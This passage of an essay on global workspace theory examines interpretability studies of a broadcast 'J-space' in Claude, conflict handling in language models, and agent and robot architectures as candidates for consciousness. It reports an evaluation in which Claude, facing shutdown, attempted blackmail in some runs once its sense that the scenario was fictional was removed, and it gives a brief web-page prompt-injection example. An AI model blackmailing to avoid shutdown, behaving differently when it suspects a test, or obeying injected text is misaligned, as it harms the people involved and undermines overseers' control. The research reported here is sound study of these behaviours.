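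Dehaene and Naccache had two other doubts that led to new tests. Twenty-five active concepts seemed far too many for a workspace, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. The experiments with lists brought the number closer to the human range. A model could also hold two concepts at once, but had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of a content into the workspace. They blended the input codes for two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the model's activity changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. When the blend was most ambiguous, some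 sentences produced one country and some the other.

The network settled a conflict between two interpretations, but the J-space may not have been responsible. The abrupt switch appeared in the model's activity as a whole. The J-space developed a sharp transition in slightly earlier layers, but this does not show that it caused the rest of the activity to switch.

In a model that also processes images, the image encoder looks more like a specialist. Huang and Wang built a version of the lens that can read concepts in both the image encoder and the language model that receives its output. Two questions about the same picture, one about an object and one about its colour, made different concepts readable in the language model. Replacing a concept redirected answers that needed several steps of reasoning, and the effect was generally stronger when the researchers changed a set of related words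 instead of one. They found similar patterns across several families of models. But the image encoder finishes before the language model combines the picture with the question, so it too receives no broadcast in return.

### The football test

Even a perfect broadcast channel might carry finished answers that other modules only repeat. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu tested whether a module repeats an answer it receives or uses the message to compute one. They trained a small language model whose modules can exchange information only through a workspace. One module has records of who holds each object, and another has records of where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both sets of records.

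In one input, Jeff has the football in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football in the kitchen. The researchers took the first module's message about the second input and inserted it into the run with Jeff.

| What the location module does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Relays the answer from the other input | Kitchen |
| Combines "Bill" with its own records | Hospital |

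The answer was the equivalent of "hospital" in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without the transplant. The message worked by changing which record the location module looked up. When the researchers left the transplanted message in place but restored the module's original memory queries, the original answer returned in all but one case.

Other models with much the same design behaved differently. Two that differed only in their training data answered almost every question correctly, and both failed when the researchers switched off the workspace. After the transplant, one gave the "kitchen" type of answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other gave the "hospital" type in all 512. In two further models, one module could read all the records, and these models barely used their broadcast. They still answered 2,017 of 2,048 questions correctly with the channel silenced, and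 inserting a broadcast from another input changed no answers.

The France and China experiment provides similar evidence for Claude. One change led to different correct answers to different questions, which supports the claim that other processes compute with J-space contents rather than only repeating them.

He and Wu's modules normally compete for a share of the broadcast. In four models, the researchers fixed the shares so that no message could gain an advantage, and the receiving modules still computed with what they received. Modules can therefore use a broadcast without competing to enter it. The football task also had no conflict to settle, since only one person held the ball.

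### Broadcast contents in a conflict

Some of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments involved a conflict, and they produced mixed evidence about whether the J-space helps to settle it. In one, the researchers asked Claude to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then made it start a new reply by selecting the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space right after that selection. Claude still went on to argue for the option in 88 per cent of cases, and it almost never backtracked.

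When the researchers made Claude begin a reply with a factual error or attribute the wrong preference to someone else, it corrected itself or ended the reply in nearly every case.

The "BUT" was available in the broadcast, but the model followed the text already on the page. This is some evidence against the idea that whatever enters the workspace takes control. A workspace could still settle other conflicts, because "BUT" may indicate a problem without specifying an alternative.

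Other contents of the J-space did change the outcome. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from emails that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space as it read the emails. When the researchers removed a set of such words from the J-space, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognizing that the situation was artificial had therefore helped prevent blackmail, although in most runs without those words the model still refused on ethical grounds.

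Dehaene and Naccache describe a closer parallel to suppressing an action. The model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. After "France" was removed from the early part of the J-space, the model could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Removing "France" from later layers made the word less likely under both instructions.

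The model apparently needed an early, widely available representation of "France" in order to block it. Blocking here seems to depend on the content being blocked, unlike in the Sheffield model, so this is the best evidence that the broadcast contributes to arbitration. But a component that reads "France" and lowers its score could be one of several, some raising the score and others lowering it.

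### Conflicts between facts and instructions

Research on contradictory facts suggests that language models handle conflicts through several circuits rather than a central one. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) looked for a general conflict circuit in models that had learned incompatible facts. It searched for attention heads that contributed strongly in at least half of a thousand conflicts, but intervening on those heads had only modest success in steering the answers. The paper concludes that separate circuits probably retrieve the rival facts and that the more strongly activated circuit determines the answer. It acknowledges that the search alone cannot rule out a general circuit.

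The strength of a model's knowledge also matters when a document contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) used a subject's popularity to estimate how thoroughly a model had learned about it. When the prompt drew on both the document and the model's own knowledge, models were less likely to follow the document on popular subjects. One Llama model followed the document 85 per cent of the time when its own knowledge was least certain and 54 per cent when it was most certain. This resembles the competition between saliences in a robot, and it requires no component that receives all the bids.

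*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that half of the attention heads that most strongly pushed the model towards the prompt in one type of conflict pushed it towards its memory in another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that changing one head may therefore not steer a model reliably, and that the effects of several changes do not simply add up.

Developers usually want their own instructions, in the system prompt, to override the user's. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible requests, such as writing in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. When there was no conflict, every model followed either request at least 94 per cent of the time. When the two requests conflicted, the rate at which they followed the system prompt ranged from 10 to 96 per cent across models.

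Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest score. Even in this model, a simple classifier used the residual stream to predict which side would win, with 97 per cent accuracy, before the model produced the first word of its answer. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the wording of the instructions were 80 per cent accurate. The researchers then tried to change the outcome by adding a direction to the stream. Adding an average of directions from four conflicts increased how often the model obeyed the system prompt from 13 to 53 per cent. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes increased it to only 16 per cent.

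The readable signal need not come from an arbiter, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues interpret it as evidence of an internal arbitration process. As in the mouse brain, a signal that predicts a choice may reflect a result reached elsewhere, and many components could have contributed to the total that the classifier reads. The steering experiment shows that some directions in the stream can affect the outcome, at least for conflicts over format and style.

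### How like subsumption is it?

The closest counterpart to Brooks's suppression comes from a much simpler task. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", but a model may tend to repeat "John". *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined sentences with a repeated name in models of three sizes. In each fully trained model, it identified the attention head that most strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. These heads attended to the second mention of the repeated name and helped lower that name's score. Replacing a head's output with an average weakened the preference for the correct name.

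The order of development also resembles Brooks's method of starting with the lowest layer. During training, the models had a harmful tendency to write the repeated name before they developed a way to suppress it.

But a suppressing signal in Allen replaced the usual message completely, however important that message was. An attention head can only add to the residual stream, and a strong enough proposal can outweigh what it adds. With made-up scores, the competition might look like this:

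| | Mary | John |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy names | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Suppressing head | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 |

"Mary" wins here, but if the copying heads gave "John" a score of 5.0, "John" would win by 3.0 to 2.0 despite the suppression.

A transformer's layers also depend on one another much more than Brooks's did. Each of his layers could keep the robot moving if the ones above it failed. A transformer's later layers work on the output of the earlier ones, and training adjusts all of them together. Brooks also decided in advance which signal would override which, whereas the prompt can change which of the competing signals an attention head strengthens.

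Rosenblatt's driving robot, whose behaviours vote for and against each turn, is a better comparison. The model's final step adds up the support for each word and gives the highest probability to the word with the highest total. That step is central, because every influence on the next word passes through it. But it receives only a combined score for each word, with no record of which goal or instruction the support came from. It selects words, much as the muscle in Sherrington's account expresses the outcome of a contest between the reflexes that share it. The votes are also less independent than those in Rosenblatt's robot, because later components take in what earlier ones have added and adjust their own contributions.

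On present evidence, language models seem to settle many conflicts through competition among components, while the J-space supplies some of the contents that influence those conflicts. Nobody has shown whether a conflict between two goals can also be settled within the J-space.

### An experiment that would decide

Suppose a language model reads that a robot's battery is at 10 per cent, with a charger to the left and a sample to the right, and has to answer "left" or "right". A researcher could vary the battery level to find where the model switches from "left" to "right". She could then use the lens to hold "recharge" and "collect" at equal strength in the J-space, without changing the rest of the model's activity. If the answer still switched at the same battery level, the model would be settling the conflict outside the J-space.

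If the answer no longer depended on the battery, she would need a version of the football test. She could take "recharge" from the J-space in the low-battery case and insert it into a case with a full battery, a sample to the right and a charger straight ahead. If the model answered "right", the insertion had no effect on the answer. If it answered "left", it had repeated the earlier answer. If it answered "ahead", it had combined the inserted goal with the charger's new location.

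That still wouldn't show whether the J-space carried a decision or a bid. To find out, she could repeat the transplant while gradually increasing the sample's value.

| Result | Where the model settles the conflict |
|---|---|
| The answer follows the battery even with both goals held equal | Outside the J-space |
| The answer depends on the J-space, and a transplanted "recharge" wins however valuable the sample is | Before "recharge" enters the J-space, or in the competition to enter |
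| The answer depends on the J-space, but a valuable enough sample beats a transplanted "recharge" | In later components that weigh what the J-space contains |

The middle result would come closest to a workspace that arbitrates. To confirm it, the researcher would have to show that neither goal was reliably ahead elsewhere in the network before one entered the workspace. She should also test the method on small models built to settle the conflict in each of the three ways, as He and Wu did with models built to relay or recombine.

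If the answer did not change, the result would be harder to interpret. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and a goal such as "recharge before collecting" may not correspond to one. The experimenter would need to check that holding the two words equal had really removed the difference between the goals, for instance by asking the model which goal was more urgent. If the model still answered correctly, the lens would have missed some of the broadcast.

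## How do agents and robots built on language models choose between goals?

A language model by itself produces text. To make it act, developers put it inside a program that keeps a memory, runs tools such as a web search or a motor command, and feeds the results back to the model. Researchers call the combination a language agent. The program may contain an arbiter, a shared store, both or neither, regardless of what happens inside the model. Anyone who can read the program can check which of these it contains.

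### From a simulated village to a workspace

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. These agents live in Smallville, a simulated village that exists only as text. Each agent records its observations, beliefs, goals and plans in a file called the memory stream, and the language model scores every entry for importance. When the agent has to act, a retrieval function ranks the entries by importance, recency and relevance to the situation, and passes only the top entries to the model.

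One language model makes all of an agent's choices, so arbitration is centralized at the agent level, even if many components compete inside the model. The memory stream also resembles a workspace, since perception, planning and action all use it. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude these agents are probably not conscious, even if workspace theory is true. Every observation goes into the stream, so observations don't have to compete for entry. And because one store handles perception, belief and planning, it is unclear whether the agents have separate modules working in parallel.

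Their remedy splits the stream into three modules, one for perceptions, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. A central workspace forms plans and chooses actions. A competition function periodically selects which items enter the workspace. The most salient perceptions always get in, and beliefs, desires and plans compete for the remaining places based on the same three scores.

Suppose the robot is such an agent, with equal weights and only two places for beliefs and desires.

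| Item | Importance | Recency | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The battery will last eight minutes" | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| "Bring back a sample today" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| "Corridor B is closed" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The first two items enter the workspace, and the robot plans to recharge by way of corridor B because the workspace does not contain the fact that the corridor is closed. If that plan raises the third item's relevance to 0.9, the item's total rises to 2.2 and it displaces the sample. The robot can then correct its route, but the workspace is too small to also hold its other goal.

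Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require the workspace's contents to influence what enters next, and the correction depends on this influence. They think the relevance score provides it. But they define relevance by the agent's "current situation", so the score meets their condition only if that situation includes the workspace's current contents. A programmer could easily ensure this.

In their design, the workspace sends its results back to the belief module and the desire-and-plan module, but not to perception. This meets their own broadcast condition but not the stricter GWT-3.

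None of these changes involves retraining the language model. If the argument is right, a programmer could make an unconscious agent conscious by rearranging the files and functions around the same model. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt workspace theory, or at least this reading of it.

### Is something missing?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider two objections. One is the familiar problem that a handful of neurons could come close to meeting their conditions. The other is that researchers developed workspace theory to separate conscious from unconscious information within a person, so it may not separate conscious systems from unconscious ones. Both objections suggest that people have some further property that the theory leaves out because everyone it was tested on has it.

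They reply that a critic should name the property. It might be the ability to represent things, to think or to act as an agent, and they argue that language agents have all three. It might also be a point of view, meaning the ability to distinguish changes the agent causes from changes that happen anyway. They suggest a programmer could supply this by keeping a list of the changes the agent has caused.

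That last suggestion is too easily satisfied to be convincing. An animal's ability to tell its own movements from the world's affects everything it perceives, whereas a list in a file might affect nothing. The minimal implementation problem easily recurs whenever someone adds a condition, as it does here.

Another difficulty is that the three modules may be one language model called three times with different instructions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their argument doesn't depend on whether an agent uses one model or several. But if specialised processors matter because they contribute different abilities, three calls to the same network are a weak example of them. An agent with a separate image network for perception would be a clearer one.

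They also mention testing for a workspace by looking for the behaviour that led psychologists to propose one. In the attentional blink, for example, people who attend to one image often miss a second that follows very quickly. A similar lapse in a language agent would be evidence of a bottleneck, and this evidence would not depend on anyone's diagram of the program.

### Is the context window part of the agent?

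The context window is the text that a language model can use at one time. It may include instructions, retrieved memories, results from tools and the model's own earlier words. If the program adds "charger to the left" to the window, the model can use it to plan a route, estimate the journey time and write to the operator. The words also reach the model's earliest layers, unlike the contents of the J-space, which can't reach those layers within a single pass.

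The context window therefore works as a broadcast medium. It is a poor bottleneck, because modern windows can hold a whole book, but a retrieval function that admits only a few memories can act as the bottleneck instead. As with any shared store, something other than the window has to choose between goals, and here the model does so.

Whether this amounts to a workspace depends on which system is the candidate for consciousness. If the candidate is the trained network alone, the context window is outside it, and any broadcast must happen between the network's layers. If the candidate is the network together with its program and text, then writing a sentence and reading it back is an internal loop, and the agent belongs with systems that combine central arbitration and broadcast.

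*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that nobody can draw this border in advance, because its position depends on the task, the prompt format, the available tools and other circumstances. It compares the problem to a long-running debate about whether human thinking is confined to the brain.

A person who loses a notebook can still remember what she was doing, but a language agent whose context window is emptied has usually lost its goal. This is a reason to count the window as part of the agent. However, outsiders can also write in it. If the agent opens a web page that contains the words "ignore the battery", those words enter the window without competing with anything. The workspace in the theory is different, because contents enter it by winning a contest among the system's own processes.

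### Agents built around a workspace

In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2024) aimed to meet all four workspace indicators in one trained system. Their agent contains no language model. It navigates a realistic simulated environment using one module for images and another for audio. At each step, an attention mechanism determines how much to take from each module and how much to keep from the previous step. The updated workspace contents then go back to both modules.

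They compared it with a standard recurrent network, which also carries information from one step to the next but has no workspace. The workspace agent performed better and more reliably when its working memory was small. The advantage disappeared as the memory grew, which one would expect if a workspace helps mainly when memory can't hold everything.

The connections inside the sensory modules suggested that the agent relied more on the broadcast than on the workspace's own feedback to process information over time. Measuring connections gives weaker evidence than replacing a message and observing what changes. To keep training stable, Dossa and colleagues had to stop error signals from passing back along the path from the workspace to the modules. Training therefore didn't directly adjust the workspace's contents to suit the modules that received them.

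The agent always had the same goal, so the experiment compared ways of using information and did not test how a workspace handles a conflict between goals.

*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) describes Global Workspace Agents, a design that includes an explicit choice. Several language-model agents with different roles take turns in a repeating cycle. An Attention Agent retrieves relevant memories, a Generator proposes several thoughts, and a Critic comments on each thought and scores it from −5 to +5. A Meta Agent then picks one and decides whether the system should respond or run another cycle. The system adds the chosen thought to its short-term memory, which is part of the state that the agents receive in the next cycle.

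The Meta Agent is a central arbiter, but it uses the Critic's comments as well as its scores. If the Critic gave "collect the sample" a 4 and "recharge" a 3, but noted that the battery might not last, the Meta Agent could still choose recharging because of the comment. The Sheffield robot's selector could not have done this, since it received only saliences.

In workspace theory, different modules compete to broadcast their contents, whereas here one module, the Generator, writes all the competing thoughts. Shang describes agents that step in when a broadcast concerns them, but the published algorithm calls them in a fixed order.

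A further mechanism is meant to stop the system from going round in circles. It adjusts the Generator's temperature *T*, which controls how random its output is:

T = T₀ + α · e^(−βH)

*H* is the entropy of the latest thought across a set of topics. It is high when the thought is spread evenly over several topics and close to zero when the thought clearly belongs to one. With two topics, T₀ = 0.7, α = 0.6 and β = 3, a thought split evenly between them has *H* = 0.69 and gives a temperature of about 0.78. If the thought belongs 99 per cent to one topic, *H* falls to 0.06 and the temperature rises to about 1.21.

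This may help a conversation, but it could interfere with pursuing a goal. A robot that thinks about recharging for several cycles would have a low *H* throughout, and the rising temperature would push it towards other ideas before it had found a route. *H* is also low when a thought moves entirely from one familiar topic to another, so the formula can't distinguish repetition from a change of subject. Shang provides the prompts and code but reports no experiments, so how often either problem arises is unknown.

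*Unified Mind Model* (Hu and Ying, 2025) presents a theoretical model that starts with a workspace and removes the broadcast. A central module gathers information, makes a decision and sends it to every specialist. A separate "driver" sets the goals and revises them as the work progresses. Hu and Ying completed the paper in March 2023 and released it two years later.

The version they built, MindOS, sends each decision only to the tools that need it. Each tool has a clear description, so the language model can choose which ones to use. Hu and Ying say this makes the system much more efficient, but they give no measurements. MindOS also has preset triggers that produce a response immediately, without going through the central module, much as a reflex in one of Brooks's robots could act without a planner.

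Some agent designs drop broadcast because it is most useful when a system can't tell in advance which process will need a piece of information. A language model that can read descriptions of all its tools can often identify the right one and send the information directly to it. Flexible use of many tools is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a workspace. By contrast, *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) uses competition and broadcast to monitor the health of an agent's tools, and presents this as ordinary engineering without claiming to model a mind.

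### Teams of agents

An agent can also delegate to other agents. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's programming tool in which a lead agent gives work to several teammates. The teammates research, debug and build in parallel while coordinating with one another.

Suppose such a team has to repair a security flaw and finish a new feature. The lead sends one teammate the message "repair the login page". This message has far more content than a salience of 0.62, but it is an assignment rather than a broadcast because only one agent receives it. If the teammate then discovers that the login page also handles payments and tells the whole team, the agents can use that finding in different ways. One can write a new test, another can change the design of the feature, and the lead can revise the schedule.

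The team's place in the two-by-two table depends on how its developers set it up. If all messages go through the lead, and the lead passes on only what each teammate needs, the team has central arbitration without broadcast. If everyone also reads a shared record of findings, the team has both central arbitration and broadcast. If the teammates also choose their own tasks from a common list and settle any overlap among themselves, the team has broadcast with distributed arbitration.

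Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people and agents working in the same workspace, where people choose the goals and set the strategy, and Claude carries out the work. This workspace is a shared place to collaborate. Unlike the workspace in global workspace theory, it need not have a limited capacity or any competition for entry.

Agents might also not read a shared record. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* proposes its transplant test for any system whose parts pass messages, including agents, so the test could help check whether they do. An experimenter could replace "the login page handles payments" with "the login page handles refunds" and see which agents' work changes. Deleting the record would be less informative, because the agents might find the same fact by reading the code. In small models with a second route between modules, the paper found that switching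 off the workspace made little difference, although the transplant showed that the modules were using it.

If a team of agents did meet the conditions for a workspace, it would be a candidate for consciousness. Each member, with its own memory and context window, might be one too. Workspace theory has no rule against one conscious system containing others, whereas integrated information theory allows only the set of parts with the highest Φ to be conscious. A meeting of engineers also makes findings available to people who use them in different ways, and hardly anyone thinks the meeting has experiences. A workspace theorist who agrees that it doesn't must explain either why a team of agents is different or what both are missing.

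One possible answer is that the members are too independent. An engineer can leave the meeting and keep thinking, while a brain region cut off from the rest does very little. Most software agents are like the engineer because each can continue its task without the team, so the individual agent is the more natural candidate.

### Without a single body

The robot has to choose between recharging and collecting because it has only one set of wheels. A software team may not have to choose, because it can assign the security flaw to one agent and the feature to another, and start another if a third task arrives.

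Being able to pursue several options at once weakens one argument for having a workspace. In a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, Dehaene and colleagues argue that any animal or autonomous AI system must combine its evidence to reach a single decision, because it has to act in one way rather than several. But a software team with two explanations for a fault can test both at once on separate copies of the program. It has to choose one only when it changes the version that customers use.

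Agents still come into conflict when they share something they cannot copy. Two agents may need to edit the same line of code, spend from the same account or use the same limited supply of computing power. Programmers often handle the first case with a lock, which lets one agent edit a file while the others wait. This settles the conflict locally, without regard to urgency. A shared budget is more like the robot's wheels, because someone has to weigh one task against another before spending the money.

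This affects what investigators can conclude from AE-1, the agency indicator. A team that never weighs its goals against each other may be unable to, or may never have needed to. To find out which, an experimenter would have to make something scarce, for instance by allowing enough computing time for only one of two important tasks and then changing how much each is worth.

If Morsella is right that consciousness serves to settle conflicts over control of skeletal muscle, a team of software agents lacks the kind of conflict that would make consciousness useful. Workspace theory doesn't require that kind of conflict, so it can treat the team and a robot alike.

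### Robots that run at two speeds

Large models are too slow to control a hand directly, so some robots pair one with a smaller, faster network. The company Figure announced one such system, Helix, for its humanoid robots in 2025. Its large model processes images and language and updates its output seven to nine times a second, while the smaller network sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

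If someone tells the robot to put a cup in a drawer, the slow model combines the instruction with camera images and condenses the result into a list of numbers, which it passes to the fast network. The fast network also receives camera images and joint positions, so it can correct the hand if the cup slips. It issues 22 to 29 commands for each update from the slow model.

In Helix, the slow model's message to the fast network has content, because it must convey what to do and to which object. But the fast network is the only recipient, and it sends no comparable message back. The slow model gets information about what happened from the next images. Helix therefore has a channel for content but doesn't broadcast that content to many processes.

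It does not choose between lasting goals either, since a person supplies the instruction. If an engineer let the slow model choose between recharging and tidying, that choice would be central, while the fast network would work out the details of each movement. This division would be similar to the one between an octopus's brain and its arms.

Nakanishi and colleagues give an example of what a fuller broadcast might add. As a robot reaches for an object, its vision module estimates the object's location and its hearing module picks up a spoken correction. The workspace combines the two and sends the resulting plan to every module, so the touch module can prepare for contact while the vision module focuses on the right place.

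| System | How it settles goals | Who receives the content |
|---|---|---|
| Smallville agent | Centrally, through one language model | All its processes can draw on the memory stream, but nothing competes to enter |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's redesign | Centrally, in the workspace | Two of its three modules |
| Dossa and colleagues' agent | It has only one goal | Both sensory modules |
| Global Workspace Agents | Centrally, through the Meta Agent | The agents that take part in the next cycle |
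| MindOS | Centrally, apart from preset triggers | Only the tools that need it |
| Lead agent with teammates | Centrally, unless teammates choose their own tasks | One teammate, or all of them if they use a shared record |
| Helix | A person supplies the goal | The fast network |

### What the assessments measure

Little has been published on consciousness in language agents, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes. The broadest attempt to quantify AI consciousness, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), assesses language models rather than the agents built on them. It combines thirteen views of consciousness, called stances. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators. These estimates bear on twenty broader features, such as agency and selective attention, and each stance specifies which features count as evidence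 of consciousness and how strongly.

For language models from 2024, the combined evidence had a likelihood ratio of 0.43, so it was less than half as probable if the models were conscious as if they were not. Shiller and colleagues started every system at a one in six probability of being conscious, or odds of 0.2. Multiplying by 0.43 gives odds of 0.086, a probability of about 8 per cent. The ratio was 4.6 for chickens and 0.05 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The researchers warn against taking the 8 per cent literally, because the starting figure was largely arbitrary. They put more trust in whether the evidence raised or lowered the probability and in how the systems ranked.

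The estimated probability that language models are conscious varied widely by stance. It rose to 57 per cent under a stance based on cognitive complexity, but fell under the workspace stance and under one based on embodied agency, where the models were among the weakest candidates. Shiller and colleagues add that AI systems that control robot bodies might do better on the embodied agency stance. A robot such as Helix could therefore score higher for pursuing a goal with a body, even though it never has to choose between two goals.

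The model's workspace stance relies on six features, including selective attention, modularity and coherence. Agency is not one of them, so evidence that a language agent can weigh its goals would not count directly in favour of a workspace. Other stances do use agency, and one of the indicators is whether a system can make motivational trade-offs, such as balancing food against safety, regardless of where in the system this happens.

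The model also treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, so it cannot yet represent a theory in which broadcast matters only if the system also has a central arbiter. Shiller and colleagues suggest adding links between features in a later version and plan to apply the model to language agents.
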